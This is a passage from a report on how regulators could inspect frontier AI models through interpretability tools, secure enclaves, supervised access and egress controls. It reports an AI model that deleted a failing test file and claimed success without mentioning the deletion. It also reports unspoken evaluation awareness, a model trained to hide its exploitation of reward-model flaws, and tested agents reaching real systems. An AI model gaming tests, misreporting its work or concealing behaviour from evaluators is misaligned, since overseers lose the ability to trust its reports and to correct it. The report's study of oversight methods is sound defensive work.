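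A regulator can learn little by reading the weights directly, because they are a trillion unlabelled numbers and nobody can tell from reading them whether the model can, for example, write exploits. Comparing two versions is more useful. If the regulator subtracts the helpful-only version's weights from those of the version on sale, it can see which layers differ most and try its probes and steering there first.

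The main advantage of having the weights is that the regulator can carry out every operation in this section without asking the developer to add a function, and can use methods that researchers invent after the evaluation starts. An endpoint that runs the regulator's own code on the weights offers most of the same freedom without creating another copy of them.

### Tools that put activations into words

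A probe can find only what it was trained to find. A regulator that doesn't know what a model may be hiding needs a tool that can generate hypotheses.

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations from a large dictionary of directions:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is the direction in the dictionary for one feature, each *f* measures how strongly that feature is active, and *b* is a fixed starting point. Training makes the reconstruction as close as possible while keeping most of the *f* values at zero. A person or another model then reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and names it, for example "memory error". If that feature is active while the model generates text describing a faulty program as fine, the regulator has a reason to investigate.

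A sparse autoencoder's dictionary may lack a feature for something the model is doing. In one training task, Anthropic told Mythos Preview to fix five failing software tests without modifying the test files. The model's fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. A second tool detected signs that the model had been thinking about how its work would be graded. The sparse autoencoder had no feature for this, and Anthropic suspected the dictionary was too small to include one.

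That second tool was a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry useful information. The paper's autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

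The descriptions are easy to read, but many contain false details. For example, when given a text about Korean historical records, the tool named a specific source that the text did not mention. The researchers found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated over several tokens were more often true. They could check this only for claims about the text the model was given, because nobody can directly check a claim about what the model was thinking.

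Anthropic used the verbaliser to look for unspoken evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview. It took simulated conversations designed to expose bad behaviour and removed any that brought up testing. The verbaliser then described the activations at the token just before each of the model's replies, and a grader checked the descriptions for signs of awareness. Anthropic separately checked whether the model's own text mentioned a test.

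Awareness showed up in the activations alone in 6.5% of the replies, in the text alone in 0.8%, and in both in 0.3%. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. Apollo Research cites the gap between 6.5% and 0.8% as a reason to give evaluators access to activations. For comparison, Anthropic ran the tool on about 2,700 replies from its staff's everyday use of the model for programming and found signs of awareness in only seven, or roughly 0.3%.

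The comparison makes it unlikely that the tool's detections were random. But everyday programming is much less dramatic than the simulated conversations, and Anthropic accepts that high-stakes real use might set off more false alarms. The tool also missed most of the awareness that the model had put into words, detecting only 0.3 of the 1.1 percentage points. This may be because it was applied to a single token and the idea came up later in the reply. The 6.5% is best treated as evidence that unspoken awareness exists, not as a measurement of how common it is.

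Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method further on Opus 4.6. They found awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. When they rewrote prompts to be more realistic, the measured awareness stayed the same or fell. They recommend using the tool to compare tests, which suits a regulator choosing between two versions of a scenario. Such checks are still needed, because Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5 also shows significant evaluation awareness that it does not always state.

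### The developer's tools or the regulator's own

A sparse autoencoder or verbaliser works on the model it was built for, and perhaps on closely related models. A regulator therefore has to borrow the developer's tools or build new ones for each major model.

Building these tools is slow. *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, discusses collecting activations for 3 billion tokens. This would take 347 days at 100 tokens a second and less than two days at 20,000, but Goodfire had to modify its serving software to reach roughly that higher speed. For the assumed model, the activations from one layer would fill 98 TB, so training the tool while the activations are being produced would be better than storing them all.

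Verbalisers also take a lot of compute. The main stage of training one for Gemma-3-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, took a day and a half on 16 accelerators. The verbaliser then writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so covering a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in longer transcripts. Their verbalisers seemed to work on differently fine-tuned versions of the same model, though they had not studied this carefully. If so, one verbaliser could serve for both the version on sale and the helpful-only version.

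Borrowing the developer's tool avoids most of the cost but leaves the regulator dependent on the company it is checking. The developer chose the tool's training data, its size and the layer it reads. Any of these choices could cause the tool to miss something, even if the developer acted in good faith.

An audit of a deliberately misaligned model shows how much such choices matter. Marks and colleagues built the model in 2025 for an exercise that compared auditing teams with different kinds of access. It was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. The researchers first trained their model on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 such flaws, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws and to conceal that it was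 doing so.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents audit this model with different tools. Agents with a verbaliser could find the hidden aim without the model's training data, which successful agents in earlier work had needed. Typically, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the activations with the verbaliser, and found descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the aim behind them.

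A verbaliser that read activations from a layer just before the middle of the model revealed the hidden aim, while one that read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned some of the habits but not the aim. A regulator that borrowed only the second tool could have missed the aim and had no reason to suspect the tool.

Training data was also strong evidence, and agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training often found the invented study there almost immediately. A verbaliser gave these agents no further advantage. A regulator that can get access to both the training data and the model's internals should therefore search the data before spending money on verbalisers.

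The audit has weaknesses as a test of regulatory methods. The researchers were evaluating their own tools on a model with a deliberately planted hidden aim, and they changed the scoring rules to credit evidence from inside the model. The change was reasonable because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but no independent team has yet shown that the tools would find an aim that arose by accident.

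A sensible compromise is for the regulator to borrow tools that are hard to build and make simpler ones itself, such as probes, which it can train in minutes once it has the activations. It can test a borrowed tool by fine-tuning a copy of the model to have a hidden behavior and checking whether the tool reveals it. According to Apollo Research, the EU's Code of Practice already includes activations and gradients in adequate access for a developer's own evaluators where appropriate, so a signatory should have software that a regulator could share.

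### Running experiments beside the model

Software that serves models to customers, such as the widely used open-source program vLLM, is built for speed. It combines tokens from many customers into one forward pass, spreads each pass over several accelerators, and discards activations as soon as the next layer has used them. When a regulator steers one conversation, the software has to identify that conversation's activations and change only those, to avoid altering other customers' answers.

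For this reason, *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) described vLLM and its main rivals as offering only black-box access. Add-ons have since changed that. *vLLM-Lens*, released in 2026 through the UK government's code repository, keeps track of the rows so that vLLM can return activations and apply steering. Extracting one layer's activations from a 30-billion-parameter model slowed it by about 20%. The developers also ran three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1 trillion parameters, in under four and a half minutes on 16 accelerators. Sixteen accelerators of 80 GB hold 1.28 TB, so the model's weights must have taken up well under 2 bytes each.

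A developer can no longer plausibly say that reading activations at this scale is impractical. But vLLM-Lens works only on the residual stream and doesn't provide gradients or fine-tuning. *vLLM Hook*, a similar plugin, also covers attention, the part of each layer that selects information from earlier tokens.

Large models have long been hard to study, so interpretability researchers have often used weaker ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed 184 interpretability papers and found that about 61% of those published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on a general-knowledge test, even though much better open models were available. Results from weak models may not carry over to stronger ones. vLLM-Lens's developers cite work that found evaluation gaming in GLM-5 and evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.5, but neither in smaller models. A regulator should therefore practise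 on a small model but draw its conclusions from the model it is investigating.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built two linked systems to make large models easier to study. NNsight is a programming tool, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that keeps large open models loaded on shared machines. Together they let researchers send an experiment to the model instead of downloading the model or its activations:

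1. The researcher writes ordinary code on a laptop, using an outline of the model that contains no weights. The code might say to read layer 80, subtract a direction, and save the score for "C".
2. NNsight doesn't run the code. It converts it into a graph, a list of operations with links that show where each one reads from the model and where it writes back.
3. The laptop sends the graph to NDIF, which passes it to every machine that holds part of the model.
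4. The machines run the model and carry out the researcher's operations at the right points in the forward pass.
5. NDIF returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

The last step greatly reduces data transfer. To apply a probe to 100,000 tokens, the regulator would send the probe's 16,385 numbers and receive one score per token, about 400 KB in all, whereas downloading every layer's activations would transfer 393 GB.

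The same method works for gradients, changes to the weights and small training runs. Experiments that change weights use a copy, so they don't affect other users' results. Sharing the model also saves time because users don't have to reload it for each experiment. In tests with models of up to 66 billion parameters, the remote service was faster than a dedicated machine for models with about 3 billion parameters or more.

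Anthropic's internal system Garçon runs any code a researcher writes. This is more flexible than using graphs, but sharing one running model between users would be unsafe, so each user needs a separate copy. A regulator could work this way if it had its own copy of the model, which would take at least 25 accelerators in the example. A developer may prefer graphs because it can check each operation before running it, although it would then also see what the regulator is looking for.

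NDIF offers only models with public weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that closed-model companies could run the same software while keeping their weights secret, and have invited them to do so. The regulator would then need no copy of the weights, but it would rely on machines the developer controls.

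## Choosing where the model runs

The regulator can test and inspect the model in four kinds of place. The developer can keep the model on its own machines and offer a remote interface, or let the regulator's staff work in a supervised room at the developer's site. Both sides can send their secrets to a secure enclave, which is hardware that hides what it is processing from the machine's operator, perhaps in a data centre that neither side runs. Or the developer can give the government a copy of the weights.

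In the example, the developer wants to protect its weights, and the regulator wants to protect its 500 exploit-writing tasks. Suppose 100 of those tasks use real flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

| | Remote interface | Supervised room | Secure enclave | Government copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the weights | The developer | The developer, and the regulator's staff if it lets them | The developer only, if the hardware and code are sound | The developer and the government |
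| Who can see the tests | The regulator, and the developer if it looks | The regulator, and usually the developer | The regulator only, if the hardware and code are sound | The regulator only |
| Which methods work | Those the interface offers | Potentially all | Those both sides approve in advance | All, if the government also gets the code |
| What it costs | Little for the regulator, but the developer has to build the functions | Travel, screening and escorts | A few per cent of speed, and a lot of time for agreements and code review | Accelerators, engineers and very strong security |
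| How it fails | The developer's logs expose the tests, or someone steals a login | Few people can work at once, and the developer can watch them | A flaw in the chip or the approved code exposes a secret | Someone steals the weights, and nobody can get them back |

### Keeping the model with the developer

A remote interface is the easiest arrangement to start with and the worst at keeping tests secret. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) points out that a developer's API receives every question in plain text. The developer can promise not to log the questions, but they could still end up in training data by accident. The paper cites a study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. Many of those leaks probably came from tests already on the internet rather than from evaluators' queries, but they show how easily test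 questions can enter training data.

Outsiders can also gain access through the interface. Hurel and colleagues' seven categories of security risk include stolen login details and access that continues after the evaluation ends.

In a supervised room, the regulator's staff can do more. The model normally stays on the developer's own cluster, so staff can use all the cluster's computing power without anyone moving 2 TB of weights. They can steer at one layer, look at the result and try another a minute later. Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluations because the developer keeps full control over access to the weights and training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive information only to some evaluators, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Charnock and colleagues add that companies in other industries routinely use escorts, background checks and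 document review rooms.

The room gives much less protection to the tests, because they still run on the developer's machines. It also limits how many people can work at once. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine outside scrutiny needs technical infrastructure that scales better.

### Giving the government a copy

A regulator with its own copy of the model can use any method without the developer watching. It would need at least 25 accelerators with 80 GB of memory each to hold the weights of the trillion-parameter model assumed in the previous section, and about 200 for full fine-tuning.

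A government that ran the model itself would also need the developer's code. When Google prepared a small Gemini model for an outside evaluation in 2026, its team judged that running the model with open-source components alone was too difficult. A government that received only the weights might therefore be unable to run the model.

Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights so it could keep its benchmark secret. This doesn't rule out copies for other purposes, such as the classified testing that CAISI's agreements allow.

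A stolen copy of the model does much more damage than a leaked test. The regulator can replace 500 test tasks in a few months, but the developer can't take back stolen weights, and a thief can fine-tune them to remove the model's refusals.

### How a secure enclave works

Anyone who runs a program on a rented computer faces two risks. The computer's owner could read the data, or could run a different program and send back false results. Chip makers designed enclaves to prevent both, and two parties who distrust each other can use one as a meeting place. The developer and the regulator would go through these steps:

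1. They agree on the software that the enclave will run, including an operating system with remote login removed. Each side builds the software from its public source code, or has someone it trusts do so, and computes a hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character.
2. One side rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave. The chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in main memory. The side that rented the machine can switch it off but has no other privilege.
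3. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. The chip signs these hashes with a private key, which it derives from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. The signed list is called an attestation report. It also contains a public key that the enclave has just created.
4. The developer and the regulator each request a report and check it. The signature must trace back to the manufacturer, and the hashes must match those from step 1. Each side also sends a random number with its request and looks for it in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
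5. The developer sends the weights and the regulator sends the tests, each over an encrypted connection tied to the enclave's public key. The owner of the computer carries the data but can't read it.
6. Each side reviews the code that the other wants to run. Nothing runs until both approve.
7. The enclave runs the 500 tasks, sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed on, deletes the secrets and shuts down.

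The sixth step is awkward because the code may also be secret. The developer's code for running the model could reveal how it built the model, and the regulator's scoring code could reveal what it is looking for. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. These functions are basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, and none of them can send data out of the enclave. The regulator can then be confident that the hidden code won't leak its tests, without knowing what the code does.

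This protects the tests, but their result may still be wrong, because hidden code made entirely of harmless operations could weaken the model's answers. The regulator therefore has to check separately that it is testing the right model.

### What both sides must still trust

An attestation report proves nothing if the chip's burned-in secrets leak or the manufacturer mishandles the keys used to certify its chips. Trask and colleagues say the privacy guarantee holds as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude. That assumption is reasonable for most commercial tests but less comfortable for a European regulator testing an American model, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are also American, and the US government has already tried to decide which foreign agencies see new models.

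Both sides also have to trust the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, because the manufacturer keeps the source code secret and nobody else can rebuild it. Shen and Qin (2026) showed in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that an attacker who controls a server with AMD's first generation of these chips can forge attestation reports using software alone. The regulator could then send its tests to an ordinary computer while believing it was an enclave. Because the attacker can forge a report for any firmware version, the regulator would have to refuse that generation of chips altogether rather than just require recent firmware.

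A genuine attestation report identifies the software that is running but doesn't show that the software is safe. WhatsApp uses AMD and NVIDIA enclaves to summarise private messages. Trail of Bits audited that system and found 28 problems, eight of them serious enough that attackers could have got round the privacy guarantees (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). A regulator should budget for a similar audit before it sends anything secret.

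The choice of building also matters because the usual security claims for enclaves don't cover an attacker with physical access, as Shen and Qin note. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that NVIDIA's H100 accelerator, which both public trials of enclaves for AI evaluation used, does not encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other H100s. The next generation encrypts both. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's enclave technology, cites two papers from 2026 on attacks that insert a device between a processor and its main memory.

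Whoever controls the building is therefore in the best position to attack the enclave. The tests are more at risk if the machine is on the developer's premises, and the weights are more at risk if it is on the government's. A neutral data centre is fairer to both sides, but each then has to be sure that the machine is really there. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) covers how to assure users of this.

### The 2024 pilot

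OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran the first practical trial in 2024 with staff from AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the experiment, which was deliberately small. Anthropic used GPT-2, a public model from 2019, rather than risk one of its own. AISI contributed five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset. The enclave was a machine in Microsoft's cloud with an AMD processor and an H100 GPU.

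Each side first uploaded a fake version of its secret in the same format as the real one. A researcher used the fakes to write and debug the test code, which both organisations then reviewed and approved. OpenMined's PySyft software sent the model and the data to the enclave, ran the test and returned the result only to that researcher.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

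For a regulator that wants to explore, the 27-minute approval is a more serious problem than the computing. If it ran 50 steering experiments, choosing each after seeing the last result, approvals at that rate would take more than 22 hours. The two sides could avoid this by approving a general program once, such as one that subtracts any direction the regulator supplies and returns only a score. But a more general program gives the regulator more chances to extract information about the weights.

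The pilot left a lot unproved. The model and the data were already public, so nobody would have lost anything if the enclave had leaked. The evaluator could see the model's full architecture, which a developer would want to hide. The test covered only questions and answers, with no steering, gradients or fine-tuning. It used a single accelerator, and the team warned that in a larger system the timing of messages between accelerators could reveal details of the model.

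### A trial with real secrets

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes an evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026. The paper calls it the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested the model with unpublished questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, on topics such as weapons and cyberattacks. No model had processed these questions before. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private questions about harmful content.

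Unlike in 2024, both sides had confidential material to protect. OpenMined says Google couldn't see the questions or the model's responses, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights.

Trask and colleagues, some of whom work for Google, list several gaps. The model depended on Google's private code, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect or restrict all the code that handled its questions. Nobody outside Google could rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because the build requires Google's secret signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report.

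Google was therefore the developer, the owner of the cloud and part of the checking process. The evaluators had to rely partly on Google to hide their questions from Google. The 2024 pilot was better in this respect, because Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the enclave and neither was a party to the test. A regulator should insist on a cloud that the developer doesn't own and should verify the attestation itself.

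The model was also small by current standards. It ran uncompressed on one accelerator with 80 GB of memory, so it had fewer than 40 billion parameters if each took 2 bytes. The assumed frontier model is at least 25 times as large.

Money is probably not the main obstacle to further trials. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $10.9 million over two years to OpenMined for this work, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation*. Trask and colleagues say legal agreements and code review now hold evaluations back more than computing does. Charnock and colleagues mention the inconvenience of needing everyone online at the same time.

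### Large models on many accelerators

Both pilot teams put the loss of speed below 5%, but they took this figure from other work. Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the loss in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, using a machine with eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 accelerators. They ran each workload with the protection on and then off, changing nothing else. The largest model they tested had 397 billion parameters.

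| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Answering questions on one accelerator, with well-tuned software | Under 1% |
| Answering questions on four accelerators, with well-tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Answering questions on eight accelerators, with well-tuned software | About 3% |
| Answering questions with unsuitable software or settings | 30% to 40% |
| Training on eight accelerators | 10% to 13% |

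Both work for the company Confidential.ai and have an interest in showing that the technology is practical, but they also published the unflattering results and explain what causes the slowdown. With protection on, every instruction that the processor sends to an accelerator takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a simplified simulation of a language model, the processor sent about 181 instructions for each step of output, and protection made the step 2.4 times as long. When the software recorded the instructions beforehand and sent them all together, the step took only 4% longer.

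A regulator that reads or changes activations often has to interrupt the forward pass between layers, which may prevent the software from using one recorded package. Its experiments could then slow down much more than ordinary question answering does. Copying activations out of an accelerator is also fairly slow, at about 10 GB a second. The 393 GB of activations from a 100,000-token transcript would take about 40 seconds over one accelerator's connection. A regulator could accept that delay for a few transcripts, but it should do most of its analysis on the accelerators.

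Each B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so eight have 1,464 GB. That gives the following results for the trillion-parameter model:

- At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights take up 2,000 GB and don't fit on one machine. The regulator would need at least 11 accelerators.
- At 1 byte per parameter, they fit with 464 GB to spare. That leaves room for tests, probes, steering and probably some LoRA fine-tuning.
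- Full fine-tuning needs 16,000 GB, which means at least 88 accelerators in 11 machines.

Asad and Grunseid assumed the hardware was secure, and did not test connections between machines or measure how long attestation takes. *C8s* (2026) describes a design for verifying a whole cluster of machines with accelerators, and Trask and colleagues name clusters as their next step. A regulator could plausibly use an enclave for a compressed frontier model today, but it should treat anything that needs several machines as experimental.

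### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer would run the test itself and then prove mathematically that it had done so correctly. The regulator would not need to see the weights or trust a chip maker.

The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, a kind of fingerprint that stops it from swapping them later. It then runs the model on a test question and proves, for example, that the weights with this fingerprint produce this answer to this question. The proof turns every step of the calculation into an equation and combines the equations into two polynomials, which are identical if and only if every step is correct.

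Comparing the polynomials in full would take far too long, so the regulator's software checks them at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree *d* are equal at no more than *d* points, so if the software picks from *N* possible points, a false answer passes with probability at most *d*/*N*. With *d* at 10¹⁵ and *N* at 10⁷⁶, that is at most one in 10⁶¹. The developer also mixes in random numbers so that the checked values reveal nothing about the weights.

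Producing the proof takes the most computation, because the developer has to process every step of the calculation again in a much more demanding form. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell wrote that it was not yet clear whether such proofs could work for the most advanced language models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues still thought that tools of this kind probably had to become more efficient before anyone could rely on them at scale.

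Suppose a proof takes 1,000 times as much computing as the test. The 3,000 long runs that took 33 hours in the earlier example would then need nearly four years of proving on the same machines. The regulator could instead have the developer commit to all 3,000 results and then demand proofs for 30 chosen at random, which would take about two weeks. If the developer had falsified 10% of the results, the regulator would miss this only about 4% of the time, since 0.9³⁰ is about 0.04. But if the developer had hidden a single working exploit, the regulator would have only a 1% chance of catching it.

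Proofs would not replace inspection even if they were free and instant. A proof covers one calculation that both sides have specified in advance, but an investigator often decides what to look at next after seeing something odd, and each new question would need a new statement and a new proof. The developer also has to see the test questions to run them, so the method in this form hides the weights but not the tests. And a valid proof that the model failed 500 tasks doesn't show whether the prompts were any good.

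### Tlaie and Farrell's proposal at full size

Tlaie and Farrell published the most detailed plan for giving outside evaluators deeper access under the EU's AI Act. They call on-site evaluation the best format but "currently unfeasible". Countries may see foreign inspectors as a threat to their sovereignty and suspect them of spying, and AI has no counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Until such an agency exists, they recommend voluntary on-site visits and remote evaluations with several layers of protection. They also want the Code of Practice to endorse deeper access explicitly.

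Their objection to on-site work is political and applies mainly to compulsory inspections abroad. It has weakened since they wrote, now that OpenAI has agreed to let the private company Goodfire analyse models on its premises. A developer that wants to avoid handing over its weights may well prefer to invite the Commission in.

For remote evaluations, Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to keep both sides' data private, but did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. Asad and Grunseid's results show that they can, at least up to 397 billion. The memory calculation suggests that a compressed trillion-parameter model would fit on the same machine.

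Other parts of the plan work less well at this size. Homomorphic encryption would let the regulator compute on encrypted weights without decrypting them, but Tlaie and Farrell say it is far from ready for modern language models. They also propose differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that nobody can infer individual pieces of data from them. The noise has little effect on an average over 3,000 runs, but it is unsuitable when one working exploit would settle the question, because the regulator needs to see that exploit exactly as the model wrote it.

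Their plan also has to protect against the threats they list, which range from an access key that someone posts online by mistake to espionage by a well-funded state. An enclave works well against a curious cloud company or a careless contractor. It is much weaker against a state that can get into the building or infer details of the model from timing and power use.

At frontier scale, the remote half of the plan is realistic for inference tests, probes and steering on one machine, but not yet for full fine-tuning.

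### A rule for choosing

Where the model should run depends on what the regulator wants to find out, how harmful a leak of its tests would be, and how freely it needs to experiment.

- A remote interface is enough if fixed tests can answer the question and the regulator can afford to replace them. This covers most checks of safeguards and many tests of ability.
- An enclave is better if the developer must not see the tests but the regulator knows in advance what it wants to measure.
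- A supervised room suits open-ended inspection with tests that are not especially secret.
- A government copy makes sense only if the regulator needs open-ended inspection with tests that the developer must never see, and can guard the weights at least as well as the developer does.

One evaluation can use several of these options. In the example, the regulator could run its 400 ordinary tasks through the remote interface and the 100 tasks with unrepaired flaws in an enclave. If the model fails suspiciously often, staff could go to the developer's site and train a probe on harmless faulty programs. The probe is tiny, so they could take it back and apply it to the secret tasks inside the enclave. The developer would see how the probe works but not the flaws, and the regulator would never hold the weights.

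This leaves the regulator few reasons to demand a copy of the model. The clearest is to fully fine-tune it on secret exploits, because the developer must not see the training data and the work needs about 11 times as many accelerators as Asad and Grunseid tested.

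## Protecting the weights and containing the model under test

Wherever the model runs, the regulator's environment contains things worth stealing, which in the example are the weights, or a connection to them, and 100 unpatched software flaws. It also contains a model that does not refuse requests and has hacking tools and instructions to break into computers.

A threat model is a list of who could cause harm and how. Here it has four entries:

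- Outside attackers, such as criminals, competitors or a foreign intelligence service, could break in to take the weights or the flaws.
- A dishonest evaluator could copy secrets, or use the helpful-only model to plan an attack of their own. A careless one could leave transcripts in an open folder.
- Someone who has already broken into the government's network could wait for the regulator's staff to log in and then use their connection, without ever attacking the developer.
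- The model itself can cause harm when it acts as an agent, because it may try thousands of approaches and find a way out that its testers overlooked.

### Rating the risks of each kind of access

Hurel and colleagues cover the human threats in the most detail. They held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts, some of them from AI developers. Their seven categories of risk are:

- model theft, either by copying the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers
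- capability reconstruction, which means learning enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one
- model manipulation, such as planting a hidden trigger
- jailbreaks and other ways round the safeguards
- accidental exposure
- credential compromise, or stolen logins
- access persistence, when an account still works after the evaluation has ended

They treat weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of the other risks. They rate how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, and "medium" means the access helps but isn't the main route. The table shows some of the ratings, with a dash where they gave none.

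| Kind of access | Theft | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure | Stolen logins | Lingering access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |
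| Evaluation data and results | – | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |

The last row is easy to overlook. A regulator's own findings are sensitive because they tell an attacker which safeguards fail.

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and accept that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google supported their project, which does not cover government regulators. The categories still apply to regulators almost unchanged, since a stolen login works the same way whoever it belongs to. In August 2025, for example, attackers stole login tokens from the supplier of an AI chatbot and used them to take data from its customers' systems. An attacker could use a regulator's account to get into a developer's systems in a similar way.

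Some ratings need adjusting for a regulator. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of theft through access to computing infrastructure as only "medium". They have in mind a side-channel attack, in which someone infers secrets from signs such as timing. That rating may be right while the developer runs the machines. But if a government runs them and holds a copy of the model, anyone who takes control of the machines can take the weights, so the rating should be high.

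The controls also assume a private evaluator bound by contract. Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical measure, including hardware security keys, enclaves and logins that expire automatically. Both sides share responsibility for nearly everything else, such as screening staff, reviewing sessions, reporting breaches, destroying data afterwards, and checking the evaluator's security before granting access, and no task falls to the evaluator alone. A government that hosts the model would have to take over the technical measures as well. Because the Commission acts under a legal power, it would also need its own rules for matters that a contract would settle with a private evaluator, such as a deadline for destroying data.

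Their list of controls doesn't cover model manipulation, although they rate that risk high when someone can change a model's internals. The regulator can largely remove the risk by altering only a separate copy of the model that never serves customers.

### What outsiders have already taken

Two incidents show how much a developer can lose through an interface and through a copy.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, using only the interface open to customers. They also found the exact width of the more capable gpt-3.5-turbo, and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI had approved the work, and the researchers deleted what they had extracted. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

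If the trillion-parameter model assumed in earlier sections has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its last layer contains about 1.6 billion weights, or 0.16% of the total, and nobody could run the model with that alone. The result is old, and it matters to a regulator mainly because a good endpoint for evaluators returns signals that public interfaces now restrict. Someone who stole the regulator's login would have access to those signals, which a customer does not. The endpoint can reduce this risk by returning only what a test needs. For the question about the faulty program, that means log-probabilities for four letters instead of the whole vocabulary.

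In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues blame a combination of human and technical errors and poor protection. Although Meta had controlled who received the model, it could not control what happened to the files once it had sent them.

### Limiting what can leave

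Egress control limits what data may leave the environment and how fast. Its simplest form is a cap on volume. The table compares an ordinary connection of 1 gigabit per second with a cap of 1 GB a day, using the sizes from earlier sections and assuming about 4 bytes of text per token.

| What leaves | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | 2,000 GB | 4.4 hours | 5.5 years |
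| One layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, to build a sparse autoencoder | 98,000 GB | 9 days | 268 years |
| Every layer's activations for one 100,000-token transcript | 393 GB | 52 minutes | 13 months |
| The text of 3,000 long runs | 2.4 GB | 19 seconds | 2 to 3 days |
| Probe scores for 100,000 tokens | 0.0004 GB | Almost instant | Under a minute |

A cap on outbound data would stretch a theft of the whole model, which could otherwise take one night, over years. That is longer than most models stay at the frontier, and it gives the host time to notice. But the cap also stops an honest regulator from taking away the activations of a single long transcript.

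For this reason, the regulator has to run its analysis code where the data is, as researchers do with the NDIF service described earlier. NDIF does this to save time, but it is also safer because only results such as probe scores leave.

The cap has to apply to the environment as a whole. If each account has its own allowance, a thief with ten stolen accounts could take the weights out in 200 days. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would cut that to 50 days, with some loss of quality.

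A dishonest evaluator could also write code that hides pieces of the weights in what look like scores. Extracting the full 2 TB this way would take 5 million batches of scores at 400 KB each. The host can slow this further by rounding the scores and limiting how many each experiment returns.

Limits on how much data can leave each day don't protect small secrets. A description of the developer's training method, or a list of all 100 unrepaired flaws, would easily fit within one day's limit. Someone therefore has to check the content of outgoing data, which is practical for a page of scores but not for a gigabyte of numbers.

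Hurel and colleagues include "no-export environments" among the measures against theft. A regulator couldn't accept an environment that nothing can leave, because it needs evidence for its decision. If the model writes a working exploit, for example, the regulator has to be able to keep the exploit and the transcript.

A cap is also no use against the model itself, since an agent can attack an outside system with a few kilobytes.

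### Tested models that reached real systems

In 2026, agents being tested reached real systems from environments run by a developer, a private evaluator and a government institute, which had made different mistakes.

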